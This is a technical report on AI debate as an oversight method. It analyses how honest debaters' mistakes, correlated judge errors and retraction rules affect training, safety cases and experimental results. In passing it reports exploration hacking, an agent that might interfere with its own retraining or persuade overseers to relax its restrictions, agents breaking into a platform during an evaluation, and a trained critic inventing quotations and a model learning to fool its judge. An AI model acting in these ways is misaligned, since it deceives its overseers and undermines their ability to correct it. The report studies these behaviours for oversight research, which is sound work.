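A company that trains a model through debate doesn't have to believe the verdict of any single debate. It uses each verdict as a reward, and over a very large number of debates, training strengthens the behaviour that earns more. If a truthful prover sometimes loses because she counted one paper too many, training can still favour honesty as long as liars lose more often. On this view, honesty only has to earn more on average, and doesn't need the near-perfect reliability that a judge needs to settle one question.

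Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they prove that the payoffs push debaters towards correct answers, although each payoff is only an imperfect sign of correctness. By their own description, they have not proved that the judge can tell who is right on every question.

### How slips blur the reward

Averaging removes random noise but requires more debates as the honest side's advantage shrinks. The table uses the earlier variant in which a program draws the subclaim, with ρ at 4 and three levels, where the best-hidden liar loses one debate in 64. It shows how many debates each strategy has to play before the difference between their loss rates is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. The figures are original calculations and assume that slips are independent and that every slip the program draws loses the debate.

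| Honest slip rate | Honest prover loses | Debates needed per strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 250 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 460 |
| 0.3% | 0.9% | 2,200 |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 250,000 |

A slip rate of 0.1% hardly matters to a trainer who can run thousands of debates. At 0.5%, honesty still gets a higher reward than lying, but the difference is so small that it might never affect training.

Training also penalises the mistake that lost the debate, so it should make the prover more careful. But the reward records only that she lost, not whether her answer was wrong or she defended a right answer badly. When she loses with a right answer, training therefore discourages that answer too.

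Running more debates can't correct a mistake that a prover makes every time. If she always misreads one kind of statistical test, she will keep losing debates about it even when her original answer is right. On those questions, she may get more reward for a false answer than for a true one, even if honesty is the better strategy on average.

### When the estimator moves second

The theorem on prover-estimator debate concerns a game in which one side commits to a strategy before the other does. Suppose Alice can tell the truth, lie in the first half of her argument, or lie in the second half, and Bob has time to check one half. She gets 3 points for telling the truth, whichever half he checks. She gets 4 points for a lie he misses and none for a lie he finds, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

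If Bob commits first and chooses to check the first half, Alice lies in the second half and gets 4. If Alice commits first and Bob knows her strategy, he checks whichever half contains the lie, so she does best by telling the truth. The second outcome is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader chooses the strategy that earns the most given the follower's best reply.

Real training stops short of an exact equilibrium. In an *α-approximate* equilibrium, the follower's reply scores within α points of the best reply, and the leader's strategy scores within α points of the best strategy. With α at 0.03, Alice could lie in up to 2% of debates. Those lies should lower her average score by 0.06 points, but the definition allows her to fall 0.03 short of her best score and allows Bob to let her keep another 0.03 by checking the wrong half too often.

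Brown-Cohen and colleagues need Alice to fix her strategy first because their proof builds Bob's strategy from hers. They recommend imitating this order in training by updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honest and correct play is best whatever the opponent does, so the order doesn't matter. They expect training to reach that kind of equilibrium more reliably.

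### What the equilibrium theorem allows

Theorem 6.2, mentioned earlier, shows that wrong answers stay below a fraction 5ε of questions if unanswerable subclaims and fragile arguments each affect at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹. In training, the distance α from equilibrium, measured in reward, must also be below this limit, and the estimator must be large enough to keep a lying prover's extra reward within it.

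The factor of 5 comes from adding up everything that could hide a wrong answer. Unanswerable questions, fragile questions and the estimator's errors each contribute ε. The players' distance from equilibrium contributes the other 2ε, for the same reason that Alice could lie in 2% of debates in the small game.

If ε is 1%, ρ is 4 and there are three splits, the trainer accepts an error rate of up to one in 20 on the original questions, but the prover can face an unanswerable subclaim on at most one question in 25,600.

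The limit is so strict because the possible loss is much larger than the guaranteed gain. An honest prover is guaranteed only 1/256 of a point per debate, while the proof allows for a loss of about a whole point on a question outside the guarantee. One such loss can cancel the guaranteed reward from about 256 successful debates, so being right on average isn't enough if the rare failures are this large.

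Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that trainers could tell whether training has worked from the prover's average payoff, which falls below a known threshold if the prover can't defend its answers properly. This drop is hard to detect. With these settings, a prover that is always right averages 0.0039 points per debate against a good estimator, and one that is right 95% of the time averages at most about 0.0037. If payoffs vary between debates with a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about a million debates to tell the two apart. A high payoff may also mean only that the estimator is weak and a lying prover has learned to exploit it.

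The 5% is an average over the training questions, and the theorem doesn't restrict which ones the prover gets wrong. If 4% of the training questions are about computer security, a prover could get every one of those wrong and still meet the guarantee.

### From an error rate to a safety argument

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* asks what a developer could do with a guarantee of this kind. Its research agent works in an offline data centre for 12 hours at a time, replacing one to two weeks of human work. The agent sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The argument that this is safe rests on four claims:

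1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate equilibrium.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the system is in use, because debates about its answers and actions continue and the developers keep retraining it.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause unacceptable harm.

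Theorem 6.2 is the kind of evidence the second claim needs. The first claim also requires evidence against *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy to keep training from reinforcing it. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't relying on weaknesses that he had chosen not to exploit.

One commenter on the version that UK AISI posted online objected that developers wouldn't know when the debaters were close enough to equilibrium, because further training would probably always make them somewhat better. The theorem makes this objection more serious because, in the example above, it requires that neither side be able to gain more than about 0.00004 points by changing its strategy, in a game where the last round alone can be worth a whole point.

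The sketch gives no figure for ε, since the acceptable rate depends on how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage requires 20 bad actions. If the errors are independent, only about 0.3% of runs contain that many. But the average would also be 1% if half the runs contained 20 bad actions and the other half contained none. To keep the risk of sabotage below 1% however the errors are distributed, the average error rate would have to be below 0.02%. With ρ at 4 and three splits, Theorem 6.2 guarantees that rate only if the prover meets an unanswerable subclaim on at most one question in 6.4 million.

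The sketch cautiously assumes that every remaining error does as much harm as a capable saboteur could cause. This overstates the harm from an honest agent, whose mistakes would rarely add up to a plan. But honest mistakes may not be independent, because the same model starts each run with the same misconceptions, even though resetting the data centre stops one run from passing messages to the next.

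Retraining during use also leaves some errors in place. Let c be the most harm one decision can do, m the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions. The sketch's bound on total harm, up to a constant factor, is

c × m × √T + c × ε′ × T,

where ε′ is the error rate that remains at equilibrium. The first term is the cost of adapting to new conditions, and its share per decision shrinks over time. The second term grows with every decision. With updates every 100 decisions and a remaining error rate of 1%, the two terms are equal after 100 million decisions, and from then on the remaining errors dominate.

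Debate can train the agent on average results, but the sketch relies on individual verdicts when a single output matters a great deal, as the finished paper does. A separately trained version of the model debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it wins every debate. If mistakes made a sound paper lose 3% of its debates, a check of 20 debates would reject it 46% of the time.

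### When one error is too many

All of this applies only to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do little damage. If one action can cause a disaster, the fourth claim fails by definition. The third fails too, because the developers can't wait for a disaster and then train the system not to repeat it. If its errors were independent, an agent that is right 99.9% of the time would have a 63% chance of getting at least one of 1,000 such actions wrong.

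The sketch offers two hopes for high-stakes settings. Developers could hold debates about proposed actions before the system carries any of them out. Human judges might also make fewer mistakes when the consequences are more severe, so the remaining errors would be minor. The sketch presents both as research directions and acknowledges that its whole argument is weak with current techniques.

Even the offline data centre example may not be low-stakes. In the online discussion, one of the people behind the sketch called its low-stakes claim the weakest part, because the agent might interfere with its own retraining or persuade someone to relax the restrictions. Lechner and colleagues argue that keeping AI systems aligned with human interests is difficult in practice, citing the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform.

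### Forgetting how to catch a lie

A good average can also hide the training cycle mentioned earlier, in which honest debaters forget how to refute lies and one of them goes back to lying. A developer who stopped training just after that happened would release a system that had learned to lie.

One remedy is to keep older versions of the debaters and reuse them as opponents, so that the challenger continues to encounter lies. The first published version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, trained against a pool of its earlier versions, but later versions did not, so the cycle isn't inevitable. Updating the estimator more often than the prover wouldn't help by itself, because the estimator would see no lies in its extra practice against an honest prover.

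Lechner and colleagues show that winning a debate can be a very poor indicator of being right when the challenger doesn't challenge. In their example, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round. The prover gives an answer and chooses one of two arguments. The first settles the question correctly, while the second leads the judge to accept whatever the challenger says.

Suppose the challenger always agrees with the prover. A quarter of the time, the prover starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. It wins with these choices, so it never changes them and keeps giving the wrong answer. Averaged over all starting choices, the prover loses at most 1.5 rounds however long training lasts, but at least a quarter of its answers are wrong. If the challenger always disagrees instead, the prover gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average during all of training.

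The agreeable challenger meets the standard goal of minimising its worst-case losses, because in the worst case it loses every round whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses it could have avoided. Ordinary training might also teach it to disagree, since disagreeing would win it some rounds, but it would have to try disagreeing first.

### Wrong verdicts during training

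According to the safety case sketch, random errors by human judges should "wash out over the course of training", leaving only systematic errors to worry about. In the learning model of Lechner and colleagues, however, if there would be d wrong answers under a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can force a number of wrong answers proportional to d × k.

The proof uses a single question with 4d possible arguments. Either the answer is "no", or it is "yes" and exactly one of the arguments would convince the judge. If d is 10, the debaters need 20 rounds to test all 40 arguments at two per round. If they alternate between "yes" and "no" during those rounds, they give 10 wrong answers. But if the judge may wrongly reject the convincing argument five times, the debaters have to test every argument six times before they can rule out "yes". That takes 120 rounds and produces 60 wrong answers. The proof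 shows that no strategy can average many fewer than 50 wrong answers.

In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus a smaller term. Debaters see only whether one set of arguments convinced the judge, so a wrong verdict can hide the one piece of evidence they needed. Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy that keeps the expected number of wrong answers to at most 16 × d × k. Their bounds are for debaters who cooperate to find the truth, but the lower bound also applies to opposed debaters, because cooperating debaters could copy anything they did.

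This theorem bounds the judge's errors. When an honest debater makes a mistake and loses, the judge may have ruled correctly on the arguments it was given, and that verdict doesn't count as an error in the theorem's model. Nobody has proved a similar bound for debaters' mistakes.

Another of their examples suggests how the two kinds of error interact. The right answer is the same in every round, and each debater chooses between two arguments. Of the four combinations, three lead a reliable judge to the right answer and one to the wrong answer. Debaters who choose at random therefore mislead the judge a quarter of the time, much as if they had slipped up. They can still learn the answer by going with the majority of past verdicts, and they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many rounds they play.

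If the judge also gives the wrong answer in a random third of rounds, the verdict is right exactly half the time (two-thirds of three-quarters) and gives the debaters no information. They are then wrong in half of all rounds, more often than the judge. If the judge errs in less than a third of rounds, random errors average out. With a judge who errs in 10% of rounds, the same method of proof shows that there are fewer than 17 mistakes on average.

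The example can be extended to other slip rates. If the debaters mislead the judge with probability s and the judge independently gives the wrong answer with probability j, the majority of verdicts points to the truth only while

(1 − s)(1 − j) > 1/2.

Debaters who make mistakes 10% of the time can learn from a judge who is wrong in up to 44% of rounds, but if they make mistakes 40% of the time, the judge can be wrong in no more than about 17%.

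## Whether a mistake can be corrected or averaged away

Even if training rewards honesty on average, an honest prover who miscounts still loses that debate. Changing the rules might help her, either by letting her withdraw the mistake when her opponent points it out or by having the debaters argue the same question several times and the judge count the results.

### What a right to retract gives each side

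In the 2018 game, Alice loses if she changes her vacation suggestion from Alaska to Hawaii after hearing Bob argue for Bali. Irving and colleagues concede that this rule would be unnatural in a human discussion, where people learn from each other as they talk. But they had in mind fully trained debaters, who would already be using the best arguments available and would have no reason to switch.

A debater who makes a mistake does have a reason to retract it. For example, Alice correctly says that there are eight primes up to 20, but counts five in the lower half and three in the upper. Bob disputes the five. If Alice may retract, she changes both counts to four, which leaves no error for Bob to dispute.

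Now suppose she falsely claims a total of nine, with five in the first half and four in the second. Bob disputes the five, so she changes her answers to four and five. He disputes the new five, and she changes them back. Her total is still wrong, but the error is always in the half that Bob isn't disputing.

A liar could stall forever if retractions were unlimited, but an honest prover who makes one mistake needs only one retraction, which suggests limiting the number allowed. The table gives original calculations for the tree with six levels and four subclaims at each split, assuming that both sides make mistakes 1% of the time and that the honest prover's opponent notices every mistake he is shown.

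| Retractions allowed | Honest prover loses | Liar beats an honest challenger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 7.7% |
| 63 | Almost never | 50% |

The first retraction removes most of the honest prover's losses, provided she recognises her mistake when the challenger disputes it and replaces it with correct answers. Each retraction also gives an honest challenger one more choice to get wrong, but this helps a lying prover only a little.

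Allowing retraction does more harm when a program draws the subclaim at random, as in Li and colleagues' variant of the protocol. With ρ at 4 and three levels, random draws expose a well-hidden liar in one of every 64 debates on average. If she may withdraw one falsehood and have the program draw again at that level, the rate falls to one in 256. The judge then needs 766 debates instead of 191 for a 95% chance of catching her at least once.

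The honest prover still gains from this trade, because she now loses a debate only if the program draws two of her slips. To win all 766 debates 95% of the time, she needs a slip rate below about 0.33%. Without retraction, she would need a rate below 0.009% to do the same over 191 debates.

That improvement depends on her noticing the mistake when she looks again. If she still believes a tenth of her mistakes, the limit drops to about 0.02%. If she still believes more than a quarter of them, she is worse off than if she couldn't retract at all, because the extra debates hurt her more than the corrections help.

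### Conceding an objection

The rules Barnes and colleagues published in 2020 allow limited retraction. A debater can concede an objection, which then becomes part of her own argument, or contest it. The next round is about one of the contested objections, and whoever wins that round wins the debate. If the debaters contest nothing, the judge decides whether the claim under discussion is better with or without the objection to it.

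Conceding a claim removes it without replacing it, which works well for arguments that can tolerate errors. If Alice has counted 66 papers in favour of her statistical assumption and concedes one, she still has 65 out of 99. A concession wouldn't fix her prime count, because conceding that there are four primes below 10 leaves her with four and three, which don't add up to eight.

A liar can also make concessions. If only 49 of Alice's 66 papers are sound, she could concede 16 bad ones and still have 50 left to claim a majority. A limit of 5 on ρ would stop her after four, since each concession makes her conclusion more fragile. But if Bob draws papers at random and she concedes each bad one he draws, even four concessions reduce his chance of catching her at that level from 26% to 0.07%, so the rules would need a separate cap on concessions.

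Barnes and colleagues also noticed that debaters would decide whether to concede an objection based on their odds of winning, not on whether the objection was true. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that has a better chance than that. Suppose a false objection would convince the judge 20% of the time. The honest debater would win 80% of the time by contesting it, so if she would win 85% of the time after conceding, she does better to concede. The judge has instructions to treat conceded objections as probably valid.

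Good-faith backtracking is a stricter form of correction described for experiments with people. When a debater gives an answer that the opponent didn't expect, both return to the round the question was about. The debater settles on an answer, and the opponent may then choose different moves. Alice could correct her five this way, but she couldn't switch back to it later. The procedure relies on good faith because a debater who expects to lose could keep asking to go back.

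### Ten copies and one bad answer

The 2020 rules also give opponents a powerful way to find mistakes. In cross-examination, a debater questions a copy of the other debater as it was when it made a particular statement. The copy has no information about what happened later.

Barnes and colleagues introduced this to stop liars from exploiting vague language. In one of their physics debates, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The overflow doesn't follow if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, and the displacement doesn't increase if it includes the air inside. A copy has to choose a meaning before it knows which part of the argument the opponent will attack.

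The opponent may put the same question to about ten copies and show the judge whichever answer it likes. If each copy slips 1% of the time, the chance that at least one gives a wrong answer is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%.

With five such questions, it is nearly 40%. The judge's instructions make this worse for an honest debater. The judge is told to assume that at least one side never lies or misleads, so a debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that it has done either. One careless answer out of 50 could look like such evidence.

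The opponent also chooses what to ask. A commenter on the rules worried about questions so obscure that two honest copies could easily answer them differently. If each copy gets such a question wrong 30% of the time, at least one of ten copies will get it wrong 97% of the time.

Showing the judge all ten answers would fix much of this. If the judge ignored disagreements unless at least three copies disagreed with the majority, an honest debater with a 1% slip rate would look inconsistent about once in 9,000 questions. A liar whose copies split 60–40 between two meanings would still look inconsistent 82% of the time, compared with 99% if one dissenting answer were enough.

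Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem in the last round of prover-estimator debate. The prover must supply the basic facts without seeing the debate that led to them, which stops it from tailoring them to its argument. It supplies each fact only once, so the estimator can't search for a bad answer.

Barnes and colleagues also worried that their instructions to the judge could make honesty hard to learn, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a debater no reason to become slightly more honest. The same commenter replied that the more dishonest of two debaters would usually be the first to say something provably false. If one debater is wrong in 1% of its claims and the other in 10%, and they make claims at the same pace, the more accurate one makes the first error in about one debate in 12. However, judges would have to penalise errors on minor points, and a debater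 caught in one would insist that it didn't matter.

### Majorities and single losses

Repeating the whole debate and taking the majority result can help if the honest side wins more often than it loses. This is an application of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, under which a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided they are independent and each is right more than half the time. The table compares a majority of 11 independent debates with a rule under which the honest side must win all 11.

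| Honest side wins one debate | Wins a majority of 11 | Wins all 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | Less than 0.01% |
| 55% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 97% | 4% |
| 90% | 99.97% | 31% |
| 99% | Almost always | 90% |

If the honest side wins fewer than half of its debates, taking a majority vote over several debates makes it even less likely to win. In the two-state model, an honest side that makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, against a dishonest side that makes none, wins 37% of 100-round debates. It would win a majority of 11 such debates only 18% of the time.

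Li and colleagues can't decide by majority vote over repeated debates, because a well-hidden liar who wins 63 debates out of 64 would win the vote. In their analysis, the judge runs the debate about ρᵈ × log n times, where n is the length of the question, and rules against a prover who loses even once. A fallible prover's risk of being ruled against therefore grows with every repetition.

A judge could also count losses and set a threshold between the honest prover's loss rate and the liar's. With ρ at 4, three levels and a slip rate of 0.1%, an honest prover loses about three debates in 1,000, and the best-hidden liar loses about 16. If the judge rejects any answer that loses eight or more of the 1,000 debates, she wrongly rejects about 1% of honest provers and accepts about 1% of liars. The single-loss rule needed only 191 debates, but it required a slip rate eleven times lower.

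Irving and colleagues suggest a different kind of majority vote, among several judges who watch the same debate. This could correct a judge's error but not a debater's.

### When the same mistake comes back

These calculations assume that mistakes in different debates are independent, which is true of careless errors but not of misconceptions. If Alice wrongly counts the same paper among her 66 every time, and tells the truth about it whenever the program draws it, she loses about one debate in 66. The best-hidden liar loses one in 64. The judge can't tell them apart by counting losses, however many times the debate is repeated. Alice could still avoid losing by retracting if she recognised her mistake when the program drew the paper.

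Statisticians describe this dependence with a correlation, c, between errors. It is 0 if errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone is always wrong together. If every pair among k votes has the same correlation, the votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent ones. As k grows, this approaches 1/c. At a correlation of 0.01, no number of votes is worth more than 100 independent ones, and at 0.4 the ceiling is 2.5.

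Language models often make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them corrects few errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, barely more often than the best single model, whereas independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

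Using different companies' models helps only somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

Better models do not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

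Recent models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been, and their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

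These studies measured errors in judging and answering questions, and debaters' mistakes may be more or less correlated than those errors. But a repeated debate would normally use the same model each time, which is a reason to expect at least as much correlation. The closest comparison is from Hossain and colleagues, who trained two copies of a small model that differed only in the random seed. The two copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same test.

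An example constructed for this report shows what a correlation of 0.4 between errors could do to a majority vote. Suppose an honest side wins 75% of its debates overall, but only 20% on the fifth of questions that it finds confusing and about 89% on the rest. A majority vote over 11 debates raises its success rate to 80%, whereas independent errors would have allowed 97%. More debates won't raise it further, because they make defeat more certain on the confusing questions. The same correlation could do more or less damage if the errors followed another pattern, and Hossain and colleagues warn that the number of effective votes doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be.

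When a single loss is enough for rejection, correlated losses can help the honest side. If the honest side loses 3% of debates independently, the 20-debate check of a research paper rejects 46% of sound papers. If it instead loses every debate on 3% of sound papers and none on the rest, the check rejects only that 3%, though those papers can never pass.

The same difficulty arises when pieces of evidence in an argument share a source. AISI's research agenda raises the questions of how to recognise independence in particular fields, such as engineering or mathematics, and whether the debaters could settle whether evidence is independent in a further debate. A model that overlooks a shared source when building an argument might well overlook it again in that debate.

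*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, the forum post that raised this objection to the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate, gives an example. If a shared blind spot makes every piece of evidence fail together 1% of the time, each piece is 99% reliable, but the majority is still wrong 1% of the time, however many pieces there are. The corrected theorem doesn't have this weakness, but majority votes over repeated debates do, as would any attempt to make a fragile argument robust by adding more evidence of the same kind.

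The post suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates and distrusting majorities when it is too high. The estimate needs a long record, and a dishonest prover could behave well until it had built one.

Developers could also repeat the debate with a wider mix of models. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six frontier ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% by themselves. Adding weaker models as debaters would probably make slips more independent but also more frequent.

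## What experiments and computing disputes show

The calculations so far have assumed a slip rate. No published experiment appears to have measured one in a deep recursive debate, but people and models have lost many debates while defending right answers, and some studies record why. The honest debater, the judge or a badly chosen question can cause a loss, and few studies separate these causes.

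### The physics debates of 2019

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues staged debates at OpenAI over short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One person defended the right answer honestly and another defended a clearly worse one. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

The team began with free-form debates and recruited judges online. It then switched to very capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. In theory, the honest debater keeps the argument on the flaw in the liar's case, but the liar could pretend not to understand a question or answer it with another question. The honest side did especially badly when it could only attack the liar's case and the liar had set the problem up in a misleading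 way, using claims that were each true.

The remedy was recursion, under the rules described earlier for contesting and conceding objections. Each debater made two to four claims per round. Barnes and colleagues hadn't settled who should choose which contested objection to debate next, so they cautiously let the malicious debater choose.

This gives him the powers of the observant opponent described earlier. Suppose the honest debater makes four claims in each of three rounds and gets 1% of her claims wrong. He sees all twelve, and at least one is wrong in 11% of debates. If every such mistake lost the debate, the honest side would miss the 90% target even with a perfect judge. (This is an original calculation, and it ignores the right to concede an objection.)

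A year later, Barnes and Christiano described a version that picked at random between the topics the two debaters wanted. A dishonest debater could then stall by returning to the same question whenever his topic was picked, so Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose. This discourages stalling, but a debater who has spotted a real mistake will still be willing to give up the points.

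Honest arguments also turned out to be long. Barnes and Christiano published two unfinished ones, each with around 30 claims covering less than half of the full tree. In a tree of 60 claims, a debater with a 1% chance of error on each claim makes at least one mistake 45% of the time. Some of the claims at the bottom of the tree were too close for a person to judge. The two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, who could therefore lose there without making a mistake.

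One loss is hard to classify. Beth Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. As the honest debater, she knew that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would win. She was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say where. Barnes and colleagues treat the argument as too confusing for either debater. But a better physicist might have found the flaw, so whether an argument counts as obfuscated depends partly on who has to answer it.

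Sometimes the difficulty came from the question. While building dishonest arguments, the team found that several promising problems were underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for a different answer. On a question about slinkies, the debaters knew the right answer from videos but couldn't find a compelling explanation for it.

Barnes and colleagues gave up statistical comparisons so they could change the rules quickly. Their work therefore shows many ways an honest debater can lose, but not how often each happens.

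### Why honest people lost 24 debates

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, argue over questions about science fiction stories. Both debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, about 3.5% of the story on average. The judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% when they talked to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

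The researchers then labelled every lost debate with its causes. Their percentages correspond to 24 lost debates, which gives these counts for the main causes:

| Cause | Source of the error | Lost debates |
|---|---|---|
| Important evidence left out | Honest debater | 11 |
| No reply to the opponent's points | Honest debater | 5 |
| A false statement that the opponent exposed | Honest debater | 2 |
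| A clear argument overlooked | Judge | 9 |
| A false intuition followed | Judge | 7 |
| Debate ended after one round | Judge | 6 |
| False premise or plainly wrong answer | Question | 3 |

The study counts losses in which the honest debater made a mistake, but it can't show how often the mistake caused the loss. A debate can have several labels, so one in which the honest debater left out a useful quotation and the judge stopped after one round appears in two rows. Between 11 and 19 of the 24 losses, or 7–12% of all the debates, had a label for an honest debater's error, including one debate that was simply confusing.

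Omissions were much more common in these losses than false statements, which are the main concern of the theory of recursive debate. But the researchers labelled only lost debates, so nobody knows how many false statements honest debaters made in the 130 debates they won.

The format also penalized mistakes less than recursive debate does. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to their answer. If a careless remark lowered that probability from 90% to 80%, the honest debater lost 0.17 points. In a recursive debate, the same remark could become the disputed claim, and the honest debater could lose the whole debate over it.

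Michael and colleagues expect more skilful debaters to use evidence better. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too, and that the judges may have succeeded partly because the dishonest side made mistakes. In the two-state model, the rate of those mistakes is the liar's slip rate, l, which the study doesn't measure. Identifying a liar's mistake would mean inventing a better lie and guessing whether the judge would have believed it.

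The two best judges judged 36 debates between them and were right in all of them. This suggests that a careful judge can often make up for an honest debater's omissions. But 36 debates without a loss are compatible with a true loss rate of up to 8%, and these judges were singled out because they did well.

### What an honest critic misses

The early experiments with language models provide little evidence about how honest debaters' mistakes affect debates. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges made fewer errors with debate than with a single adviser. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to report that training debaters made judges more accurate. Both studies measured how often the judge was right, which does not separate honest debaters' mistakes from those of dishonest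 debaters and judges.

A newer experiment comes closer to testing an honest challenger. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model write a program or solve a visual puzzle. A critic then took a position on the solution, free to agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They tested five pairs of debater and judge on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. They did not tell the solving models to lie, so the wrong solutions were ordinary mistakes.

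The debating models solved 60–74% of the problems alone. Even when they were only trying to judge whether a finished solution was correct, they were wrong 9–24% of the time. Most of the critics' errors were approvals of wrong solutions rather than invented objections, so the challenger's more common mistake was missing a false claim.

In three of the five pairs, the judge approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often when it heard the critic as well as the proposer, and it rejected right solutions about as often. In the notation used earlier, F(h) fell and T(h) hardly changed, so the critic widened the gap that training needs. The effect could be smaller against a proposer that had learned to lie well.

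The judges in these three pairs also repeated the critics' mistakes. On a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, each judge came within three points of its critic. A judge that depends this much on its critic can't be much more reliable than the critic.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution, and debate didn't help. The judges also did less checking of their own. In one pair, the judge had done some checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in only 31% when a critic was also present. This is the judge's failure, but it would also leave an honest debater's mistakes uncorrected.

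A critic can also make a judge doubt a good objection by raising bad ones first. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reported this in 2026 after running debates in which the critic couldn't reason privately before it spoke. The critic often listed several supposed flaws, realised that they weren't flaws, and then found a real one. By then, the judge had grown suspicious and might not believe it. If the critic could reason privately first, the judge wouldn't see most of these mistakes.

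### What a trained critic attacks

Critics behave differently once training rewards them for winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to play both Alice and Bob in debates about competition mathematics. Alice wrote a solution, Bob wrote a critique of at most 150 words, and a weaker model, kept fixed during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was her share of the votes, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

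Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. A prover with a right answer therefore almost always faced a hostile challenger, as in the pessimistic calculations.

Bob did look for real slips. One of his two main strategies was to point out steps Alice had skipped or claims she hadn't justified, which the judge found convincing. The other was to quibble about the wording of the problem, which rarely won him a majority of the votes. When the judge was deliberately weakened, Bob mostly bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Nearly all of his valid objections pointed to copying mistakes she had made.

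A copying mistake is a pure slip, and under these rules it should be harmless if the final answer is right. Kenton and colleagues explain that it may still do harm, because a judge that has seen a flaw in Alice's reasoning can no longer trust her answer. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which a weak judge often can't do. The study's main measures combine right answers that lost because of a slip with those that lost because of a bluff, so they don't show how much damage the slips did.

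Alice still learned, whatever the damage was. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a model trained on the same judge's votes without a critic and 77.3% for one trained on the true answers. More importantly, Alice stayed near her peak, while the model without a critic learned to fool the judge and then got worse at mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues also ran a test that separates a challenger's mistakes from a judge's. They used the true answers to train Bob, the challenger, on two separate tasks. He learned to say accurately whether Alice was right, but made slow progress at convincing the judge of the truth. Recognising wrong answers was therefore not his main difficulty. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy.

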